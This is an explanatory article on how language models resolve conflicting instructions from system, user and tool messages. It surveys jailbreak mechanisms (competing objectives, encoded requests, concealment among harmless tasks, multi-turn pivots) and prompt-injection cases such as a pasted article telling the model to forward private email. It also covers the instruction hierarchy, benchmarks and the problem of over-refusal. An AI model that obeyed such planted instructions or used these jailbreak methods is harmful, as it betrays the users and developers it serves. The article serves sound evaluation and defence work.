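# Competing objectives inside a prompt and how language models prioritize among them

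## How one prompt comes to contain several objectives

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. In a chat assistant, the person typing supplies only part of the prompt. The company that runs the service usually puts its own rules first, followed by the earlier conversation and sometimes by web pages or files that the model has fetched. Any of these can contain instructions, meaning words that ask for an action or set a limit on the answer. Researchers speak of competing objectives when a model cannot follow all the instructions at once, or could but does not. The phrase comes from a 2023 study, which used it more narrowly for a clash between the goals that developers pursue when they train a model.

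### From messages to tokens

Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by role. A system message holds general rules from the model's maker or the company deploying it. A user message holds what the person typed. Tool output is text that software returns to the model, such as a search result or a web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes these three types and a fourth, the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI later added a developer message for the deploying company's instructions, which sits between the system and user messages.

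The model receives the list of messages as a single sequence of text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains the conversion. A template joins the messages into one string and inserts short markers that show where each message starts and whose it is. Software then splits the string into tokens, which are words and word fragments. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the end, and repeats. In the guide's example, a system message asks for the style of a pirate and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there in pirate dialect. Without that marker, a model may extend the user's question instead of answering it.

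These markers are conventions that vary between models. Hugging Face shows two chat models that use different markers despite being built from the same base model, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. Some formats lack a role. The template for Google's Gemma 2 has no system message, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran that model without the safety prompt it gave to two others. Designers also choose which role an instruction belongs in. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two options: putting task instructions in the system message and the material to work on in the user message, or putting the instructions in the user message and supplying the material as context. The PLaMo team chose the second.

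A rule and a request therefore reach the model in the same form, as tokens in a single sequence, and the model runs the same computation over both. The chat format has no equivalent of an operating system's file permission check, which applies whatever the user types. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. A system message outranks a user message only as far as training has made the model treat it that way. OpenAI trains its models to rank system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool output.

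### What training adds

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular tendency to do what anyone asks. Developers add that tendency through instruction training, in which they show the model requests with good responses or reward responses that people prefer. Safety training adds a tendency to refuse, which conflicts with the tendency to comply. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) note in *IH-Challenge* that instruction training can nudge a model to comply with malicious requests, while safety training often leaves it too cautious about harmless ones, a fault called over-refusal.

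*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this idea to explain why models fail to refuse, and proposes two ways that safety training breaks down. Under *competing objectives*, a prompt forces the model to choose between a forbidden response and one that pretraining and instruction training heavily penalise. Under *mismatched generalization*, the prompt falls within what the model learned in pretraining but outside what its safety training covered, so the model answers as if no limit applied.

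They tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the responses by hand. For competing objectives, they added harmless-looking rules about wording that made the usual refusals hard to phrase. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 16%. When they reversed the rules to invite apologies and caveats, both figures fell to zero. This is good evidence that the content of the added rules mattered, not just their presence. A second test gave weaker evidence. Dictating how the reply should begin worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4, against 6% for a neutral opening, but it never worked on Claude.

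To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues rewrote requests in a text encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding, but its safety training did not cover that ability. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not remove either weakness.

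*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* reports that when a forbidden request appeared among many unrelated ones, GPT-4 complied in 44% of cases and Claude v1.3 in 47%, compared with 3% and 0% for the plain request. The paper classifies this as mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training never covered prompts of that form, even though the many tasks look like competing objectives.

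Those models are more than three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The explanation has held up better, but it is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because they had no access to the training of the models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two-part account "a prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

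### One tutor, four prompts

A school might deploy a tutoring assistant with a system message that forbids it to give final answers to exercises. This resembles real tests. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates a conflict with a maths tutor under the same rule and a user who wants the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Replying "x = −1" would break the rule, but the tutor could follow it by factoring the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asking which value of x makes the product zero. The example also suits this subject because a failure by the tutor isn't dangerous.

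In the first version, the student asks for the answer. This is a **contradiction** because no reply can satisfy both the student and the school. The model has to follow one instruction and drop the other.

In the second, the student is happy with a hint but wants it to follow thirty formatting rules, such as numbered steps, no sentence over twelve words, British spelling, and no exclamation marks. All thirty are compatible with each other and with the school's rule. This is a case of **overload**, in which a reply could satisfy every instruction but the model may lose track of something, possibly the school's rule. The line between overload and contradiction is less sharp than it looks. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that compliance fell as instructions accumulated, even with contradictory combinations screened out. It attributes part of the fall to "soft conflicts",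 pairs of instructions that a reply can satisfy together but only with difficulty.

In the third case, the student sends ten tasks. Most are harmless, such as translating a sentence or defining a prime number, and the seventh asks for the final answer to the exercise. That task contradicts the school's rule exactly as before, but it is now only one of ten. The right response is to do the other nine and withhold that answer. Declining all ten would be over-refusal. Placing a prohibited request among harmless ones is **concealment**, and a student who pastes in a whole worksheet does it by accident.

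In the fourth version, the student chats about the French Revolution, moves on to the history of algebra, and then arrives at the exercise. This is a **pivot**. The last message may be word for word the request from the first version, in which case any difference in the tutor's behaviour must come from the earlier conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes other pivots, in which each message may appear harmless while the conversation as a whole steers the model towards a forbidden response. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more failures than single adversarial prompts with the same aims. One possible reason is mismatched generalization, since most safety-training data consist of short, single exchanges, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks.

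A model that fails one version may pass another. A tutor that refuses a blunt request may still answer item seven, and one that misses the twelfth formatting rule may never give away a solution. Even among plain contradictions, results from one test may not hold in another. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini followed the system message in 96% of tutoring tests but in only 84% of a broader set of conflicts between system and user. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations and found average compliance of 84.6% when the conflicting instruction came from the user and 69.6% when it came from tool output. They concluded that this kind of robustness is "not a single uniform capability".

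A comparison across companies supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is noisier. OpenAI (2025) ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did best on conflicts between system and user messages, but did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting attempts to extract forbidden content. Claude had an advantage on the conflict tests because OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and a manual review traced most of the gap on one extraction test to errors in the automatic scoring. The tutoring test in the same exercise showed a clearer difference. Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 both resisted most attempts, but o3 gave way more often to appeals to authority or kindness, while Sonnet 4 gave way more often to claims that the tutoring rules had changed.

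The same wrong reply can also have different causes. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before they answer and sorted failures into three kinds: the model missed a relevant instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or decided correctly but then wrote a reply that contradicted its decision. The share of each kind varied by model, task and conversation length. If the tutor writes "x = −1", the reply alone does not show which of these happened.

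None of these studies tests the same model on all four versions, so the case for treating the versions separately rests on differences between closely related tests. That case is still strong enough that a good score on one version should not count as evidence about the other three.

### Attack success rate

Studies of deliberate attempts to break a rule usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge scores as obtaining the forbidden result. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. For the tutor, the rate would be the share of conversations in which the assistant gives away a final answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate depends on choices unrelated to the model's safety.

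Published success rates depend first on the number of attempts, because researchers often count a goal as achieved if any one of many tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. The 392 comes from a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival method, using one. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests on which an earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack. They sent the same requests unaltered but sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes responses more varied, and the rate came to 83%. Wei and colleagues' most quoted result, 100% for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, needs the same care because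 they counted a request as a success if any of 28 methods worked on it.

Judges make two kinds of error: they miss real successes, and they flag replies that were in fact acceptable. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Suppose two models each fail half the time. For the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but its labels give the first a success rate of 46% and the second 60%.

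A judge also needs a rule for what counts as giving the answer away, and tutoring studies disagree on it. Guo and colleagues accept hints as long as the final answer stays hidden. *SafeTutors* (2026) also counts revealing a key intermediate step, so the factored equation in OpenAI's model reply could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) goes further and counts even confirming a student's correct answer.

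The choice of requests affects the score just as much. Ten of the 160 requests just mentioned concerned political activity and were treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers the two harmless requests gets a worse score even though it has done nothing wrong.

How an attacker words and pursues a request can reverse a ranking. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested whether simulated students could extract answers to 240 school maths problems from LLM tutors instructed not to reveal them.

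| Simulated student | Qwen2.5-32B tutor gave the answer | Llama-3.1-8B tutor gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted to act as a manipulative student | 4% | 10% |
| Fixed set of hand-written attacks | 46% | 40% |
| Model fine-tuned to extract answers | 70% | 34% |

The Qwen tutor looks safer than the Llama tutor in the first row but leaks about twice as often in the last. The 4% is low partly because the prompted student performed its task poorly. In 75% of its conversations with the Qwen tutor, the student worked out the solution from the hints and gave it itself. These are small models, and GPT-5 was much harder to push into leaking, though its hints were sometimes so transparent that a stricter judge might have marked them as leaks.

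*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable when the experimenters hold these factors fixed.

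## What it means for instructions to conflict, and which should win

Scoring how a model handles a conflict requires deciding which instruction should have won. For the tutor, the decision looks easy, since the school's rule should beat the student's request. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes a general rule that the instruction from the more trusted source wins. It ranks the system message highest, followed by the user message, the model's own earlier output, and tool output. In this scheme, the system message comes from the company that built the application, so OpenAI's own rules have no separate rank.

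### The operating-system analogy

The researchers compared a language model to an operating system. A computer runs the core of its operating system in kernel mode, with access to everything, and gives ordinary programs much less access. Models at the time treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, so a sentence on a web page could carry as much weight as the developer's rules. Computer scientists had dealt with this problem in operating systems by creating levels of privilege, and the researchers wanted an equivalent for prompts. The analogy explains the problem better than it explains the solution, because training only gives a model a tendency to follow higher-ranked instructions.

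A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the rules and goals of the higher-ranked ones. The researchers called such instructions *aligned* and the rest *misaligned*. If the system message sets up a car sales bot, a user's request for replies in Spanish is aligned, and the bot should switch to Spanish. An instruction to sell the user a car for $1 is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue its task if it can, and refuse only if it has no way to proceed. A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would resist planted commands, but it would also be bad at following ordinary requests.

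Misaligned instructions include requests unrelated to the task as well as contradictory ones. For example, a user might ask the car bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation from fluid mechanics. The bot could explain it and still sell cars. Whether it should depends on whether the developer meant the job description as a limit, and "you are a car salesman bot" doesn't make that clear.

Web pages raise a similar difficulty. The researchers' example of an aligned instruction in tool output is a line on a site telling the reader to click for a basketball score, which a browsing model may well need to do. But when they built their training data, they applied a stricter rule than the one they had defined and treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

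### Ranks in OpenAI's Model Spec

The 2024 ordering also worked poorly for limits that appear nowhere in the prompt. Jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safety training, often don't contradict any earlier instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, covers this case by ranking its own rules alongside the messages. The October 2025 edition sets out the following levels (OpenAI, 2025).

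| Level | Where its instructions come from | What takes precedence over them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules |
| Developer | Developer messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Root and system rules |
| User | User messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | Everything above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Everything above, including hints from context |
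| No authority | Tool output, the model's own messages, quoted text | These count as information unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that people can change. A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, but changing a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level, on the grounds that a vague cue should not change them.

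No one, including OpenAI, can override a root rule from inside a conversation. In one of the Spec's examples, the model should refuse a forbidden request even though a system message announces a testing mode in which all safety policies are off. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't address. The new edition therefore starts from five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions, "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI did move one rule, demoting its guidance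 on controlling side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, from root to user level. The new edition also tells the model not to get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Developers can explicitly change the user-level defaults, and their instructions override the user's wherever the two conflict. Users are guaranteed only what the root and system rules provide. In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to never letting customization override anything above the guideline level. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it. These commitments are among the Spec's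 red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports as unchanged in 2026.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a different kind of document. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. When rules are ranked, an outsider can often tell from the labels alone which instruction should win. An approach based on character leaves more of that decision to the model's judgement, which may help in unforeseen cases but makes the right answer harder to check. OpenAI defends explicit rules for roughly this reason. It argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would set the boundaries itself. It also concedes that rules will not capture everything, and that autonomous systems will depend increasingly on broader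 skills and dispositions.

### Computing which instructions survive

Kariyappa and Suh turned the hierarchy into a definition precise enough to calculate with. Each message has a privilege level, and the levels run system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool, where ≻ means "outranks" and history means the earlier conversation. Each message may also carry an instruction, which is either a directive to do something or a constraint on what the model may do. Call the whole input C and the set of instructions in it I(C). Two instructions conflict if following one would violate the constraints set by the other. The *active set* A(C) is what remains after removing every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one:

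A(C) = I(C) \ { i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) outranks i and conflicts with i }

A compliant reply satisfies everything in A(C) and does not act on anything outside it.

For the tutor, suppose the input contains three instructions:

- s, from the system message: do not give final answers to exercises.
- u₁, from the student: solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and tell me x.
- u₂, also from the student: use at most fifty words.

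The rule s outranks u₁ and conflicts with it, so we drop u₁. Nothing conflicts with u₂, so the active set is {s, u₂}, and a good reply is a hint of at most fifty words.

This result depends on treating the student's two demands as separate instructions, but in the formal definition each message has a single instruction component. If the student typed both demands in one message and the model treated them as a unit, removing the unit would also remove the word limit. The problem is worse with the ten-task worksheet, where one forbidden item would make the model drop the nine harmless ones too, which is over-refusal. So the definition gives sensible answers only if something first splits each message into its smallest independent requests.

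A second problem appears with three ranks. Suppose the student uploads a worksheet and asks the tutor to follow its layout, which puts the factored equation on the first line, but then asks for the final answer there instead. The school's rule removes this second request. Because the request outranks the worksheet and conflicts with it, the formula removes the layout instruction too, even though no surviving instruction opposes it. The Model Spec avoids this because a higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower one only if it is itself applicable. An equivalent fix for the formula is to work down from the top rank and keep each instruction that is compatible with those already kept.

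### Cases the ranking does not settle

Deciding what counts as an instruction can be harder than ranking it. Kariyappa and Suh describe an assistant whose system message forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the message is data, and the assistant should report the question. If the user asks the assistant to respond to new emails, the same message implies an instruction to reveal the date. That instruction ranks as tool output, below the system message it conflicts with, so the assistant should ignore it. The assistant can still reply to the email without giving the date. A filter could not label this email correctly in advance, because whether it contains an instruction depends on what the user asks.

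Text can also have the wrong rank. In one of the Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for private data and forward it to a stranger. Because the instruction is in the user message, its position gives it the user's authority, although the user may never have read it. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the instruction, and not follow it unless the user asks again. The model therefore has to recognize when a label is wrong, which it can't do from the ranking alone.

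The formula does not resolve conflicts between instructions of equal rank. Suppose the school's system message requires replies in English and also requires replies in the student's own language, and a student writes in French. Neither rule outranks the other, so both stay in the active set and no reply can satisfy both. Under the Spec, an instruction in a later message replaces one in an earlier message at the same level if it contradicts the earlier instruction or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. Kariyappa and Suh's ranking can produce a similar result for users if a user's earlier messages count as history and so rank below the current one, but it does not resolve a conflict between two system rules.

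Recency is a crude test of what someone wants. A student working alone, with no school rule in force, might write "don't tell me the answer, even if I beg" and then beg ten minutes later. Under the Spec's rule that later messages override earlier ones, the model should give the answer. But OpenAI also tells the model to respect the purpose behind an instruction, and the student wrote the first message to stop the model from giving in to the second. The Spec gives some room for either reading, and I expect sensible people would disagree too.

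A request can also break a rule by accident. Users often cannot see developer or system messages, so a student may innocently ask for the worksheet as a table with a column for answers. The instructions still conflict, because conflict depends on what they require, not on why someone gave them. The tutor should make the table and leave out the answers. The student's motive matters more to how the tutor replies. Dropping the column without explanation would look like a mistake, and a lecture on cheating would be unfair. In a comparable case in the Spec, a developer authorizes a library assistant to output whole books, but the assistant declines to supply a full text and offers a summary instead.

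### Contradictions inside one message

Rank cannot settle a conflict within a single user message. In that case, the Spec's fallback is for the model to follow the user's evident intent, make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do any of these. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, and used GPT-4o to add constraints on matters such as length, wording and style. They then added a constraint that contradicted an existing one. One request, for example, asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Human annotators revised pairs that did not clearly contradict each other, such as "150–200 words" and "brief". This produced 864 requests with one conflict each.

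When He and colleagues asked models directly whether a request contained a conflict, the stronger models usually answered correctly. The answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Several small models did no better than guessing. Most of the strong models found conflicts between different types of constraint harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when the two constraints were of the same type, such as two lengths, and 74.6% when they were of different types, such as a required phrase and a banned keyword.

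When models received the same sort of request as an ordinary task, they seldom mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, the best at detection, did so in 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the conflict most often, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and openly chose a resolution in 9%. With five or six conflicts, it asked for clarification in 83%. GPT-4o labelled the responses and agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 400, so the gap between how often models detect conflicts and how often they mention them is unlikely to be a scoring error. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

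An obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for contradictions and ask about them. In tests by He and colleagues, this instruction raised GPT-4o's rate of asking about requests with one conflict from 1% to 96%, but the model also asked for clarification on 40% of requests with no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about 82% of requests with a conflict and 28% of those without, and users would soon tire of unnecessary questions at either model's rate.

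When models resolved a contradiction without pointing it out, the order of the instructions affected which one they followed. GPT-4o met the original constraint 87% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When a contradictory constraint came after it, GPT-4o met the original 44% of the time and the contradictory one 43% of the time. When the contradictory constraint came first, those rates were 65% and 24%. The split would have been far more lopsided if the model had always followed the last instruction.

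### Is source a good basis for rank?

The case for ranking instructions by source rests on four premises:

1. The source of an instruction is a good guide to how far the model should trust it.
2. The model can tell which source each instruction came from.
3. The model can recognize when two instructions conflict.
4. When they do conflict, the more trusted source deserves obedience.

If all four hold, a model should follow the higher-ranked instruction. None of them is obviously true.

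Trust is a much stronger reason for ranking a user above an anonymous web page than for ranking a developer above a user. Rank concerns authority to direct the model, not who has the facts right, so a web page can rank below users and developers even if it is better informed. A user can rely on a page for a train time without letting the page book the ticket. Developers, however, have interests of their own, and OpenAI acknowledges that users' goals may not match theirs. It gives developers broad latitude because it expects companies that impose excessive restrictions on users to lose business. That may work for shoppers, but a student doesn't choose the school's AI tutor and may never see its instructions.

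Applications help identify the source of an instruction by setting each message's role, so the model does not have to guess the role from the style of the writing. But one role can cover several sources. The Spec uses the user role for input from end users and also as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to supply. *The Instruction Hierarchy* advises the makers of a summarizing tool to put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. This separates the task from the text, but it also labels a third party's words as the user's. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI recommends asking for confirmation before a high-stakes action, which limits the harm but does not correct the label.

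The evidence on recognizing conflicts is more encouraging. ConInstruct found that strong models detect conflicts well, at least when annotators considered the contradiction beyond dispute. Kariyappa and Suh report that Gemma 4 31B, when asked, detected a clash between an English-only rule and a request for French almost every time, even in longer conversations where it never obeyed the rule. Cases are harder when the conflict depends on unstated scope, as with the car bot and fluid mechanics. Careful readers could disagree about whether that is a conflict at all, and better detection would not resolve their disagreement.

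Knowing who gave an instruction does not settle whether the model should obey it, because the instruction may still be wrong for the case at hand. Suppose a school tells its AI tutor not to give final answers, and a teacher asks the tutor for help preparing an answer key. The rule forbids it, though the school would probably have wanted the tutor to help. Models are usually expected to follow the spirit of a rule as well as its letter, but that helps little here because a student can also claim to be a teacher, and the tutor cannot check. A developer who wants teachers to have the answers is better placed to verify who they are and say so in the instructions.

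OpenAI's more general defence is that it does not want models to pursue its goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be making moral decisions for a very large number of people. This is a serious argument for letting users and developers decide most things, but it cannot justify the whole ranking, since OpenAI writes the root rules and has already made some of those decisions. The 2026 edition is meant to let models use judgement without giving them the final decision. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what they "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still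 decides whether to send it.

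## How often models follow the intended order of priority

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers tested the instruction hierarchy only on the company's own models, with data they did not release. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public test of 3,538 examples across nine tasks, which range from obeying formatting rules to guarding a password. Every task was run in three settings. In the first, the model received all its instructions in a single user message. In the second, the instructions arrived in separate system, user and tool messages that agreed with each other. In the third, a lower-ranked message conflicted with a higher-ranked one. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to list the verbs in a text, while the user message contained a request to translate it into Spanish.

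GPT-4o, the best of the 13 models, averaged 92% with a single message, 91% with separate messages that agreed, and 70% with messages that conflicted. Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B, the best of the open-weight models (downloadable by anyone), fell from 88% to 48%. These are average task scores, so 48% is only roughly the share of conflicts that Qwen-2 resolved correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than GPT-4o with a single message but scored only 14% with conflicts. A model's skill at following instructions therefore did not reliably predict whether it would rank them correctly. Llama also lost 13 points when the separate messages agreed, so splitting the instructions across messages caused some of its drop.

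Zhang and colleagues thought GPT-4o's lead probably came from OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. The lead was uneven, though, with GPT-4o scoring 99.7% when the system message set a classification task and about 50% when it set formatting rules. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now mainly a baseline.

### How IH-Benchmark works

The latest version of IH-Benchmark tests newer models in much more detail. McCauley and colleagues wrote 2,688 scenarios and ran each five times on 32 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so GPT-5.4 appears three times. In 499 scenarios, a user challenges a rule in the system message. In 1,824 others, text returned by a tool contains an instruction that conflicts with what the user wanted. Some of these start just after the tool has returned its output. Others place the model in a simulated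 coding, shopping or health-support job, where it must call the tools itself.

The remaining 365 scenarios contain no conflict and test whether the model can do this kind of task. Models passed 96.6% of them on the user side and 98.3% on the tool side, so lack of ability explains few of the failures in the other scenarios.

The benchmark sorts rules into seven categories, six of which apply to each kind of conflict. The table shows average compliance across all 32 configurations.

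| Category | What the model must preserve | User challenges system rule | Tool output conflicts with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format contract | Language, wording and layout of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Content fidelity | Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Disclosure control | Limits on revealing information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Capability authorization | Limits on which tools it may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
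| Parameter authorization | Limits on how it may use a permitted tool | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Semantic boundary | Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Task integrity | The user's goal and the steps it needs | Not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Each run of a scenario either passes or fails. Software checks for things such as a banned word or a forbidden tool call, and 1,103 scenarios also use a language model as judge. The judge's verdicts matched human ones on all 300 responses in a validation sample. McCauley and colleagues score a model by averaging its results within each of 48 types of rule, such as "never use this word", then averaging the types within each category, the categories within each kind of conflict, and finally the two kinds of conflict. All items count equally at each step.

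A refusal passes only if refusing satisfies the rule, and an empty reply always fails. For example, the model can decline when the user asks it to say a word the system message bans. But if the rule requires a full report of a record, a refusal fails because it leaves out the record. Some system messages also dictate how the model must refuse, in which case it must give that refusal and still keep the rule.

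In most tool scenarios, a model passes if it does not act on the planted instruction, even if it leaves the user's task unfinished, so it could have scored well by giving up. To check for this, McCauley and colleagues again used a language model as judge, on a sample of 10,000 passes. The model had fully completed the user's task in 79% of them and substantially completed it in another 17%. Fewer than 1% contained no attempt. The sample left out two types of rule for which the final reply alone could not show whether the model had completed the task.

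All three authors work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The results do not look slanted that way, since six configurations score above 95% overall. A more important limit is that the authors designed the mix of scenarios rather than sampling it from real use, so the 69.6% average does not mean that deployed models obey three in ten of the planted instructions they encounter. Each scenario also has only one user message, so the benchmark does not test long conversations.

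### What the averages hide

Overall compliance with the intended order of priority ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. Chance explains little of this gap, because no configuration's overall score had a standard deviation above 2.5 points across the five runs. Qwen 3 could do the tool tasks, passing 98% of those without a planted instruction, but it almost always followed instructions planted in the tool's text and kept to the intended order in only 5% of those cases.

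Models that held to system rules against users usually also resisted tool output, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores, but there were large exceptions. With reasoning switched on, xAI's Grok 4.20 followed the intended order in 92.7% of conflicts with users but only 61.2% of conflicts with tool output. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in all six tool categories in every run but 93.1% on system rules, mainly because it obeyed only 82% of the time when the rules limited which tools it could use.

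Closed models averaged 79.3% on tool conflicts, while open-weight models averaged 55.5%. Openness itself is unlikely to be the cause, since Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 93.0% with reasoning, ahead of several closed models.

On tool conflicts, Grok averaged 53.2% without reasoning and eight points higher with it, but the higher average hides large drops in some categories. With reasoning, compliance with format rules rose from 3.6% to 52.8%, while compliance with limits on disclosure fell from 87.9% to 46.7% and compliance with limits on which tools it could use fell from 82.3% to 46.2%. The overall score would therefore mislead a company choosing between the two versions for an agent that handles customer records.

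Format rules were the weakest category in tool conflicts. When planted text told models to change the language of their reply, they kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time. When it told them to close other people's support tickets, they followed the user's instructions 94.0% of the time. McCauley and colleagues could not rule out that developers may have trained their models against harmful actions of that kind. A request for another language also looks less suspicious, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because models followed the user's instructions only 45.4% of the time when planted text told them to misreport what the tool had returned.

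The average for tool limits in the system message is low largely because models obeyed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. A developer might expect the blanket ban to be easier to follow because it is simpler to state.

The averaging method can also change which model scores higher. This table compares GLM 5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 on tool conflicts.

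| Category | Scenarios | GLM 5 | Grok 4.20 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format contract | 576 | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Content fidelity | 528 | 56.8% | 75.8% |
| Disclosure control | 48 | 90.8% | 46.7% |
| Task integrity | 312 | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Capability authorization | 240 | 91.8% | 46.2% |
| Parameter authorization | 120 | 88.4% | 80.1% |

IH-Benchmark gives each category equal weight, so GLM 5 scores

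(38.0 + 56.8 + 90.8 + 65.4 + 91.8 + 88.4) / 6 = 71.9%.

The same sum gives Grok 61.2%. Now weight each category by its number of scenarios instead. GLM 5 scores

(576 × 38.0 + 528 × 56.8 + 48 × 90.8 + 312 × 65.4 + 240 × 91.8 + 120 × 88.4) / 1,824 = 59.9%,

and Grok scores 62.4%. GLM 5 goes from ten points ahead to slightly behind.

Format and fidelity, where GLM 5 is weak, make up 61% of the scenarios but only a third of the equal-weight score. Disclosure has 48 scenarios, under 3% of the total, but counts for a sixth of that score. The second calculation only approximates a count of passes, because each category score already gives its types of rule equal weight. Neither weighting is the correct one, since the scenario counts reflect how the benchmark was built, and equal weights assume that replying in the wrong language matters as much as leaking a ticket. Someone choosing a model for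 a particular job should start with the categories that matter for that job.

### Conflicts across languages

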